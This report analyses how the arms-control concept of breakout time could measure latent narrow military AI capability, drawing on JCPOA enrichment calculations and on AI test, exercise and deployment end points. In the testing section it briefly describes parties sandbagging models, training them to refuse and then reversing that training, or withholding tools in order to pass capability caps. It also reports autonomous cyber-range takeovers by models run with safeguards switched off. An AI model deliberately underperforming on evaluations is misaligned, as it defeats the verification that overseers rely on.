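# Breakout time as a measure of latent narrow military AI capability

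## What breakout time is and why it is proposed for military AI

Breakout time is the time a party to an agreement would need to reach a prohibited capability from its permitted assets, once it decides to do so. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Researchers have recently applied it to AI, mainly in proposals to pause the development of the most advanced models. It could also be useful in agreements that limit particular military uses of AI, because a party may comply fully and still be close to having what the agreement forbids.

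Suppose a treaty prohibits AI that selects targets for armed drones without a human operator. One member country complies, and inspectors find no such system at its bases. But it also has a large civilian AI industry, a commercial model that recognises objects in video, and thousands of small surveying drones. If its engineers could turn the model into a targeting system within weeks, the treaty would do very little to limit what the country could have next month.

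*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an early form of this problem. If a permitted system differs from a banned one only in software, a state could update the software after the inspectors leave. It could do so quickly and across many systems, far more easily than it could build missiles or enrichment plants. Inspectors would also struggle to see the difference, since a missile with advanced AI may look the same as one without it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors told a banned SS-20 from an outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, but no comparable physical measurement exists for what an AI system can do.

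Negotiators could instead judge such a treaty by estimating its breakout time, which is how long each party would need to acquire the banned capability starting from what the treaty lets it keep. If the breakout time is two weeks, the other parties have at most two weeks to notice a violation and respond before the violator has the capability. A year would give them a realistic chance of doing so.

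### The main terms

A deployed system is in service with armed forces and ready for use. US commanders used such AI systems in the 2026 war against Iran to sift large amounts of data and support their decisions, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

Latent capacity is what a party could field after some time, as opposed to what it has already fielded. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in an article for the World Economic Forum that someone could use open-source AI and a lightweight onboard processor to convert a camera drone into a lethal autonomous weapon. A country with many camera drones therefore has some latent capacity for autonomous weapons, even if its government has never considered building them.

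Narrow military AI performs one kind of military task, such as recognising targets, planning operations or attacking networks. A program that finds armoured vehicles in satellite images is an example. "Narrow" refers only to the task, so developers may have built the program for that task alone or started from a general civilian model.

The easiest civilian starting points are open-weight models, such as Llama from the American company Meta, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can adapt these models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised set of data. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) describes how Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme built its own models by fine-tuning Llama and the Chinese open-weight model Qwen. A defence ministry could similarly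 fine-tune a model on labelled battlefield images and avoid the cost of training one from scratch.

A domain cap is a treaty limit on AI capability in one named military field, such as attacking computer networks. The argument for capping single fields is that AI is too broad a technology to ban from all military use. CNAS compares such a ban to late nineteenth-century states pledging not to use industrialisation in war. Those states could not have kept that pledge, but they did agree to limits on particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, and some of those limits worked.

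Governments have taken only partial steps towards domain caps. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites this agreement as evidence of a growing consensus. The agreement covers one military field, but it restricts how the two states use AI and does not limit how capable their AI may become. United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons are broader. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) records that after more than ten years the participants had reached consensus on core principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The guiding question in the talks has been whether such weapons need new regulation, which could be a politically binding agreement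 or a new, legally binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The best-known agreement built around breakout time is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It kept enriching uranium, but on a scale small enough that producing the material for a bomb would take about a year. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons to give up, the limits capped its latent capacity. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) recounts how American politicians came to judge the deal by the one-year figure. Supporters pointed to it as an achievement, while critics complained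 that the deal secured only twelve months, and only for its first decade. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and the deal has since broken down.

### Lead, intent and usable weapons

People often confuse breakout time with three other things, and each confusion can lead to a wrong judgment about a treaty.

People discussing AI most often confuse breakout time with a lead. Breakout time is how long a single state would need to get from what it is allowed to what it is forbidden, whereas a lead is how far one state is ahead of another. Two rivals at exactly the same level have no lead over each other, but each has a breakout time.

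The two quantities can also move separately. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models an AI pause in which the leading country has halted and a follower is six months behind, meaning that the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago. If the follower advances in secret, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than the lead because the follower at first gets about 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower catches up.

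Gan then varies the conditions. A follower with as much computing power as the leader is still six months behind, but it catches up in 4.4 months. In the original case, if both countries respect the pause for two years while their chip stocks keep growing, the capability gap stays the same but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not measure any real country, but they show that an official who knows only that a rival is "six months behind" does not know much about how soon it could break out.

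The Arms Control Association describes breakout time as a measure of technical capacity, and adds that every country has one. Breakout time does not show whether a country intends to build a weapon. By June 2020, for example, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to between three and six, but the US State Department assessed that year that Iran was not working on a nuclear weapon and had not decided to build one. Iranian officials said they wanted the sanctions relief the nuclear deal had promised, and they notified inspectors of each breach in advance.

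The distinction probably matters more for AI, because private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz take this contrast from the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. A company that releases a better model for its customers may shorten its country's breakout time in several military fields at once, even though no official has decided anything about weapons.

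Finally, breakout time may be much shorter than the time to a usable weapon, let alone an arsenal. The Iranian figure covered only the time needed to produce the material for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the material into metal, build the explosive device and fit it to a missile. According to leaked accounts of an Israeli assessment from June 2020, Iran could have produced the material in six months but would have needed about two years to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association notes that one untested bomb would also have had limited military value. Someone who reads "six months" as "six months to a nuclear arsenal" will think the danger is closer than it is, and may therefore support a military strike.

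The same mistake is easy to make with military AI. After a model recognises vehicles correctly in a laboratory test, more work is needed before a brigade has drones that can use it. The amount of work depends on the field. Software for attacking networks may need little new equipment, while an autonomous drone force needs drones, communications and trained units. An estimate of breakout time for military AI therefore has to state which event it measures up to, such as a successful laboratory test or the equipping of a brigade.

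### Where the idea stands for AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time for AI as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of agreements or monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published this research agenda in May 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants the world to be able to halt development of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art.

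The agenda discusses breakout time under two topics, the control of computing power and a long moratorium on dangerous AI. On the first, Barnett and Scher ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used to train AI models, and how long a state would need to build a secret data centre. On the second, they ask how governments could lengthen breakout time, for instance by dismantling the chip supply chain, and how long it would need to be. They pose these as research questions and offer no estimates. They treat the American lead over other countries separately, which is consistent with the distinction above.

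All of this work concerns frontier AI, as do Gan's model and a September 2026 proposal for a pause in AI development based on the design of the Iran deal. This work rarely treats narrow AI as a danger. Barnett and Scher expect that some narrow systems, such as those for problems in biology and medicine, could continue to run during a moratorium.

Applying breakout time to narrow military AI therefore extends the idea. No known treaty proposal does this, although two works come close.

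*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at the AI company OpenAI, comes closer. It examines "convertibility", an established term for how difficult it is to turn civilian capabilities into military ones. This includes the research needed for the particular military use, combination with military hardware, testing, compatibility with existing defence systems, and the speed of conversion. General models make conversion easier because they can already do many things. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model could become a tool for battlefield triage, and a customer-service model could be repurposed to analyse intelligence. Convertibility covers much of what an estimate of breakout time for military AI would have to measure, but Hickey uses it to examine whether states can tell each other's civilian and military activities apart. Slow conversion makes the two easier to distinguish. Hickey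 does not propose a minimum conversion time as a treaty limit.

The other is *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an online essay that estimates a breakout time of two to five years from a sufficient lead in AI to the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. That time is measured from when one country gets far enough ahead of another, rather than from the assets a treaty permits. Much of it would go into hardware such as surveillance satellites and missile interceptors, which is a reason not to assume that every military use of AI is only weeks away.

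Limits on large data centres alone might do little to lengthen breakout time for narrow military AI. Proposals about frontier AI can partly avoid this problem because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which governments could detect and count much as inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges. Adapting an existing model may take far fewer. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that if someone could make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it, even small amounts of computing power would need attention. That may be the usual case for narrow military AI.

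### What the cap should cover

Existing definitions of military AI do not settle whether a treaty should cover latent capability. Fujimoto and Benz define arms control for military AI as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of dangerous military applications. They define military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. A commercial model with no military user falls outside that definition, even if a military could adapt it within two weeks.

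A wider limit has some precedent. CNAS points out that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles when the real worry was the nuclear warheads they might carry. A treaty limited to nuclear-armed missiles would have allowed conventional ones but would have been harder to verify, so the parties gave up some otherwise acceptable weapons to get a limit they could check.

Doing the same for AI could mean giving up much more, because the assets involved are civilian and valuable. Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that European countries should build up "AI latency", the ability to produce a good enough model quickly if a crisis cuts off their access to American or Chinese ones. They take the idea from nuclear strategy and cite Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the industry and the plutonium to make them fairly quickly. The laboratories, chips and engineers they recommend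 as insurance could also give a country a short breakout time in several military fields. A government that wants that insurance may be reluctant to accept a treaty that limits it, and equally reluctant to leave a rival's latent capacity alone.

Drafters of a domain cap therefore have to decide whether it should apply to what a party has fielded or to what it could field soon.

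## How breakout time was calculated for Iran

The estimate behind the Iran deal combined an end point, a stock of starting material and a rate of work. An estimate for military AI would need an equivalent of each. Analysts could rely largely on physics for Iran, because inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and standard formulas converted those numbers into a breakout time in months.

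### The end point

The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework that negotiators agreed in April 2015, defines Iran's breakout time as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Here it was uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (U-235). Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, usually to less than 5% for power reactor fuel and about 90% for weapons.

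Analysts took their measure of "enough" material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of U-235. Harvard's Belfer Center converts this to about 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90% in the chapter *3. Uranium* of its guide to the deal. That corresponds to about 40 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process.

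The significant quantity is a convention, and people often misread it as the minimum amount of material a bomb requires. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The figure allows for manufacturing losses, and the agency uses it to plan inspections. Other bodies use different figures, and for plutonium the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg while the IAEA uses 8 kg.

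### What the deal limited

How fast a country can reach the end point depends on how much enriched uranium it has, how enriched that uranium is, and how many centrifuges it can run and how good they are. The deal limited all of these. Its technical annex, *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, all of them IR-1s, its oldest and weakest type. For fifteen years Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium.

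Other clauses made these limits harder to get around. Iran had to store its surplus centrifuges, and the pipework that had connected them, under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could keep 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, a plant deep underground, but could have no uranium there. It could test small numbers of advanced centrifuges if it accumulated no enriched uranium from the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* explains that the stockpile limit covered powder as well as gas, so Iran could not meet it by converting gas into a powder that it could easily convert back.

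Iran could start bringing in better centrifuges after year ten, and all physical limits on enrichment would end after year fifteen. Some contributors to the Belfer guide expected breakout time to fall back to two or three months by then, and others thought it could be a few weeks.

### Separative work

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so that the heavier U-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many into a cascade. The cascade splits its feed into a product stream, which is richer in U-235, and a tails stream, which is poorer in it.

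Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed with a U-235 share f, and puts out a mass P of product with share p and a mass T of tails with share t. The total mass of uranium stays the same, and so does the mass of U-235:

F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

Combining the two equations gives the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (p − t) / (f − t)

These equations show how much material the plant needs but not how much effort. For that, analysts use separative work, which measures how much sorting of isotopes the plant has to do. The formula is:

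S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is called the value function. In *Another Dirac* (2010), the physicist Jeremy Bernstein credits it to Paul Dirac. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either extreme, because a nearly pure sample of either isotope is already well sorted. S is the value of the two outputs minus the value of the input, and is measured in separative work units (SWU) when masses are in kilograms. Analysts rate centrifuges in SWU per year, and an IR-1 produces about one.

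### A worked example

Matthew Sharp's *Coming Up Short* (2026) applies these formulas to a deliberately crude model of a breakout under the deal. In the model, Iran enriches natural uranium to 3.67% until it has enough, then enriches that material directly to 90%.

The calculation is easiest to start from the last step, which determines how much 3.67% uranium Iran needs. Sharp assumes tails of 1.5%, so each kilogram of 90% product requires (0.90 − 0.015) / (0.0367 − 0.015), or about 41 kg, of feed, which Sharp rounds to 40. A target of 25 kg therefore requires about 1,000 kg of feed. The value function, used to calculate separative work, is 1.76 at 90%, 4.06 at 1.5% and 3.03 at 3.67%. Each kilogram of product takes 1.76 + (39.8 × 4.06) − (40.8 × 3.03), or about 40 SWU, so 25 kg takes about 1,000 SWU.

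Producing the 3.67% uranium takes much more work in total. Each kilogram needs about 8.5 kg of natural uranium and 4.7 SWU, assuming tails of 0.3%. The post gives the tails as 0.003%, but its results fit 0.3%. Iran starts with 300 kg and has to make the other 700 kg.

Sharp assumes that Iran starts with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and, once the breakout begins, installs two more cascades a month, each with about 170 IR-1s. At one SWU a year per machine, this adds 340 SWU a year to Iran's capacity every month. The table applies these assumptions, with new machines starting work the month after Iran installs them.

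| Month | Capacity (SWU a year) | 3.67% uranium made (kg) | Stock at end of month (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 89 | 389 |
| 2 | 5,340 | 95 | 483 |
| 3 | 5,680 | 101 | 584 |
| 4 | 6,020 | 107 | 691 |
| 5 | 6,360 | 113 | 804 |
| 6 | 6,700 | 119 | 922 |
| 7 | 7,040 | 125 | 1,047 |

The stock passes 1,000 kg in the seventh month. By then Iran can do a little over 600 SWU a month, so the final 1,000 SWU take just under two months. The total is nine months if Iran can rearrange its cascades for higher enrichment instantly. Rearranging them would take time, so Sharp adds an allowance, acknowledging that it is rough, and estimates about a year.

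Two simplifications make the nine-month estimate slightly too short. Sharp's target of 25 kg at 90% contains only 22.5 kg of U-235, a little less than a significant quantity. The model also treats the initial 300 kg as uranium, but the deal's limit refers to uranium hexafluoride, which is about a third fluorine by weight, so Iran would start with about 203 kg of uranium. Correcting both would extend the accumulation of feed into the ninth month.

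### Why 20% is most of the way to 90%

In Sharp's model, Iran spends seven months making reactor-grade uranium (3.67% U-235) and only two turning it into weapons-grade uranium (90%). The first stage takes longer, even though 3.67% is much closer to zero than to 90%, because enrichment consists mostly of removing U-238, and most of the U-238 has to be removed early on.

Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235 and 993 are U-238. A plant that kept all 7 U-235 atoms would have to remove 965 U-238 atoms to reach 20% enrichment, and only about 27 more to reach 90%.

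Separative work follows a similar pattern. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, gives figures from a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen weapon test. With tails of 0.4%, making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 SWU from uranium at 3.67%, and about 18 SWU from uranium at 19.75%. A country with 20% uranium has already done about 90% of the work.

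This explains why negotiators worried so much about a fairly small stock. Before the interim deal of November 2013, Iran had about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%, which was nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The deal required Iran to stop enriching to that level and to dilute or convert its existing stock.

Garwin's figure of 63 SWU for enriching uranium from 3.67% to 90% is well above Sharp's 40. The difference comes entirely from their assumptions about the tails, the uranium discarded after enrichment. Sharp assumes Iran discards uranium that still contains 1.5% U-235, which reduces the enrichment work but uses about 41 kg of feed per kilogram of product, compared with about 27 kg under Garwin's assumption. A country with plenty of low-enriched uranium and few centrifuges could save time this way, but the 300 kg limit made that much harder for Iran.

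### The official figures and the assumptions behind them

The US government put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least twelve months under it. Experts from the Department of Energy and its laboratories took part throughout the negotiations, according to an official statement in The Iran Primer. The United States also had its own cascade of IR-1 centrifuges to test its assumptions about their performance, according to a newspaper report cited by the Arms Control Association.

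Outside analysts could roughly reproduce the official figures. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, uses a figure of about 5,000 SWU to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. The 5,060 permitted machines, each producing one SWU a year, would take about a year to do this. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also arrives at a year. It assumes a lower output of 0.79 SWU a year per machine, but offsets this by assuming a smaller bomb, with 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium in its finished core.

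Changing the number of machines or the feed has a large effect:

| Estimate | IR-1s in use | Feed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinonen | 18,000 | Natural uranium | About 3 months |
| Heinonen | 18,000 | Ample 3.5% uranium | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Heinonen | 9,000 | Natural uranium | 6 to 7 months |
| Heinonen | 9,000 | Ample 3.5% uranium | 3 months |
| Heinonen | 6,500 | 500 kg of 3.5% gas, then natural uranium | 7 to 8 months |
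| Wisconsin Project | 5,060 | Natural uranium | 12 months |
| Wisconsin Project | 5,060 | Ample 3.5% uranium | 2.9 months |

The last two rows show how much breakout time depended on the stockpile limit. If Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its low-enriched uranium, its breakout time would have stayed at about three months.

Breakout time also depends on the output of each machine, which was not clear at first for Iran's centrifuges. In *SWU for You and Me* (2009), Bernstein works from a statement by the director of Iran's programme that a cascade of 164 machines produced 7 grams an hour of 3.5% uranium. That implies 1.45 SWU per machine per year. Heinonen later put the actual average between 0.75 and 1 SWU. At 1.45 SWU, breakout with the 5,060 permitted machines would have taken about eight months instead of a year.

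The official assumptions were publicly disputed in the weeks before the deal. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas agreed that they gave a breakout time of about a year, but argued in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* that more realistic ones gave three months. Iran might need only 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27, which would halve the time to six months. It might also turn a sixth of its uranium enriched to nearly 20% from solid back into gas, cutting the time to four months. It could save another month by reinstalling stored centrifuges, starting with 1,000 IR-2ms, a more powerful model.

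Graham Allison and Gary Samore rejected all three changes in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, a response to an earlier Kuperman article making the same case. They expected a country building its first bomb to need more material than an expert would. They also said that Iran would need weeks or months to reassemble stored centrifuges, that inspectors would notice at once, and that Iran would have to dilute the solid uranium or ship it abroad.

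The final text largely settled the point about solid uranium in their favour, because it required Iran to make its oxide enriched to between 5% and 20% into reactor fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it to 3.67% or less. Iran's past record also suggests that it could not have reinstalled all the stored centrifuges very quickly. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* reports that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next, far short of the 13,000 or so that would be in storage. Kuperman's point about the 1,000 IR-2ms is harder to dismiss, because each had the enrichment capacity of several IR-1s and Iran would not have needed to reinstall many. Nobody outside Iran could know how much uranium its engineers would want for a first bomb.

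Because the calculation involves so many judgments, a range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* estimates a breakout time of 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6, for February 2020, when Iran was already exceeding the limits.

### Criticisms of the measure

Other critics objected to the measure itself. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association stress that it leaves out building and delivering the weapon. How much time that adds depends on whether the work can overlap with enrichment. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that in 2015 US intelligence expected the remaining steps towards a weapon to take about a year, and assumed that Iran could carry them out while still enriching uranium.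 On those assumptions, the omission made little difference under the deal, because Iran would have needed about a year to produce the material and could have finished the weapon at about the same time. It mattered much more before the deal, when Iran could have had the material in two or three months and still have been most of a year away from a weapon.

The measure also assumes that Iran would rush to make a single bomb. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) explains that this would be a strange plan, because testing the only bomb would reveal Iran's intentions and leave it nothing to deter an attack, while without a test Iran could not be sure that the bomb worked. The institute therefore distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, for one bomb's worth of material, from "effective" breakout time, for enough to be reasonably sure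 of a usable weapon. It considers even three bombs' worth a gamble. On Sharp's assumptions, producing material for three bombs would take about 22 months before any allowance for rearranging cascades, compared with nine months for one.

Breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Davenport and Masterson therefore worry that governments that rely on it too heavily will come to see Iran's pursuit of a bomb as inevitable and look for a technical way to block a political decision. US intelligence had concluded by 2007 that Iran knew enough to build a bomb, and limits on centrifuges could not remove that knowledge. Davenport and Masterson still support the limits, but want governments to also try to change Iran's reasons for wanting a weapon.

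Perhaps the most serious gap in the one-year estimate is that it covered only declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even an open breakout might not have happened at Natanz, the main enrichment plant, as the calculation assumed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that Natanz was too exposed to air strikes, so Iran would have moved the work to Fordow. Enrichment there would have been slower but much harder to stop.

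The starting point of a breakout was also uncertain. To stay under the stockpile limit, Iran had to keep disposing of the uranium it produced. The institute warns that Iran could have stopped disposing of it and blamed a fault at a conversion plant or a transport delay. Iran's stock would then have grown, and its breakout time shortened, before other governments agreed that a breakout had begun.

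### Why negotiators used it anyway

Defenders of the measure reply that producing fissile material was the slowest step and the easiest to monitor. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls this step arguably the most difficult and resource-intensive part of building a bomb, and says that Iran could more easily have hidden the later steps.

The claim that producing the fissile material was the slowest step is only partly right. Before the deal, this step was clearly faster than building the weapon. It became slower largely because of the deal, under which US intelligence expected the two steps to take about equally long.

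The claim about monitoring is stronger, because enrichment at Natanz required thousands of machines at a known site that inspectors could visit daily. The deal also allowed the IAEA to monitor the production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. These measures also gave some protection against the covert route, which the one-year figure left out. A secret programme would have needed its own source of uranium and its own plants to convert and enrich it, and Iran had previously been caught trying to import the necessary materials illegally.

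Breakout time was also useful in negotiations. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that it had helped the United States quantify its goals and structure the talks on enrichment. It gave negotiators a common scale for different concessions, so they could weigh extra centrifuges against a smaller stockpile. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would also produce a breakout time of one year. Heinonen's estimate for a similar combination, 6,500 machines and 500 kg, was only seven to eight months, so the two sides would first have had to agree on how to calculate breakout time.

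## Fixing the end point and the starting position for military AI

Analysts could use 25 kg of uranium-235 as the end point for Iran because a given weight means much the same in any country. AI has no such physical quantity, and Fujimoto and Benz note that governments also have no agreed definitions of the capabilities they might prohibit. Lonergan notes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that the United States and China have struggled even to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

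Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity because it improves other military tools and activities but is not itself a military capability. Lonergan also warns against assuming that a state crosses a clear line when it develops much more advanced future AI systems. The warning applies to narrow military AI too.

Some researchers propose computer chips as the equivalent of fissile material, because inspectors can check hardware more easily than software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews these proposals. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the computation used to train a model. Its drafters would prefer to limit what the trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They consider models trained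 with about 10²² arithmetic operations to have been harmless so far, and expect to adjust the thresholds as research advances.

That need for adjustment makes computation a poor end point. The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb depends on physics and the designers' skill, and it changes slowly, but the amount of computation needed for a given AI capability falls whenever someone finds a better training method. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computation tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and they suggest limits on military systems alone, but they present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. The end point has to describe something the AI can do, and chips should be counted in the starting position.

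### Three example domains

What the AI has to do depends on the military field. Three fields with very different equipment needs show how much this matters.

To attack a computer network, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using software tools) looks for weaknesses, breaks in and moves from machine to machine. It needs little equipment beyond computers.

In planning operations, AI drafts courses of action, which are alternative plans for which forces to send where and when. The armed forces need to connect the AI to their own data and train staff to use it.

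In drone target recognition, AI identifies vehicles or people in images from the drone's camera. The software has to run on a small onboard processor, and the party also needs the drones.

A treaty could define the end point in each field as a score on an agreed test, a demonstrated system in an exercise, or a stated number of fielded units:

| Domain | Test score | Exercise | Fielded units |
|---|---|---|---|
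| Attacks on networks | Share of hacking tasks solved | Taking over a realistic practice network | Number of cyber units equipped with the agent |
| Planning operations | Marks for written plans | Usable plans produced alongside a military staff | Number of headquarters using the tool |
| Target recognition for drones | Share of objects identified correctly in a set of images | Drones finding targets on a training ground | Number of drones in service with the software |

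### A score on an agreed test

A test is the easiest of these to check. Inspectors with access to a model could give it questions its developers have not seen, and would probably have a result within days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a rule that would require a new model to score below a set threshold on tests of its ability to do AI research.

The result depends heavily on which questions the drafters choose. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hacking challenges on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top "elite" level. A treaty would prohibit the model if the threshold were solving half the easy challenges, but not if it were solving a single elite one.

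A party that wants to stay under a cap also has an incentive to score badly. It could submit a weaker version of its model, withhold useful software tools, or train the model to refuse military questions and reverse that training later. Refusals complicate testing even when nobody is trying to cheat. In WARBENCH, a test of military decision-making, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much a test score can differ from performance in the field. The researchers gave nine models 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Each model had to propose a course of action, which earned up to ten points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting its own side. The points were then converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

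The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information. The researchers deleted sentences from the scenarios to imitate the gaps in real intelligence reports. The score fell to 0.74 with 40% of the information missing and to 0.52 with 60% missing. Replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports lowered the score more than deleting it did, to 0.48. If a treaty had set its threshold at 0.80, the same model would have been above it or well below it depending on how complete and consistent the scenarios were.

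Hardware made a difference too. The researchers ran three small models on a laptop to stand in for the limited computers available near the front. They compressed the models by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but loses precision. The score of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Even after compression, the models produced a plan within the researchers' five-second limit for urgent decisions in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

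These results are a limited guide to performance in the field. The small models scored badly before compression, and the researchers did not compress the large ones, so the experiment does not show how compression would affect a strong model. Three of the nine AI models under test also did the marking, and human experts checked the marking method on only 27 scenarios. Developers have also released stronger models since the tests in early 2026. The drops in score are probably more informative than the scores, and they suggest that a party could pass a clean written test long before its forces had a tool they could rely on.

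### A demonstrated system in an exercise

An exercise is closer to real use, because the AI has to work with a military staff or with actual equipment. Other parties could send observers. They might also detect a large drone exercise by satellite, but they would struggle to tell which software the drones were running.

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in its DASH exercises. In DASH-2, AI produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). In DASH-3, the best tool produced plans in under a minute and 97% of them were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48% for human planners, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. An end point based on speed alone would have counted DASH-2 as a breakout. If the treaty also required nearly every plan to work, breakout would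 not have been counted until DASH-3. That result may not hold in other conditions, since Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts it with recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

For network attacks, the equivalent of an exercise is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test whether models can carry out a whole attack without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models, with their safeguards switched off, took it over in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

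A range is still easier than a well-defended real network. When AISI assessed an earlier model, it cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. But the step from a range to real use is much shorter than it is for drones, because the attacker can run the same software against a real target.

Governments can delay this end point because they decide when to hold exercises. A party could test each component separately, rehearse in simulation or avoid a full demonstration until it was ready to field the system. A network attack exercise would be especially easy to hide, since a practice network can run on a few servers indoors. Inspectors could avoid this problem by running the exercise themselves on an agreed range, but the party would then have to give them its best model.

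### A number of fielded units

Even counting drones can be difficult for inspectors, as the US Defense Department's Replicator programme shows. The programme aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by summer 2025, but a former defence official said that only hundreds were in service by then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones since late 2023 and that there were "thousands more on contract". The Pentagon said little about what it had fielded.

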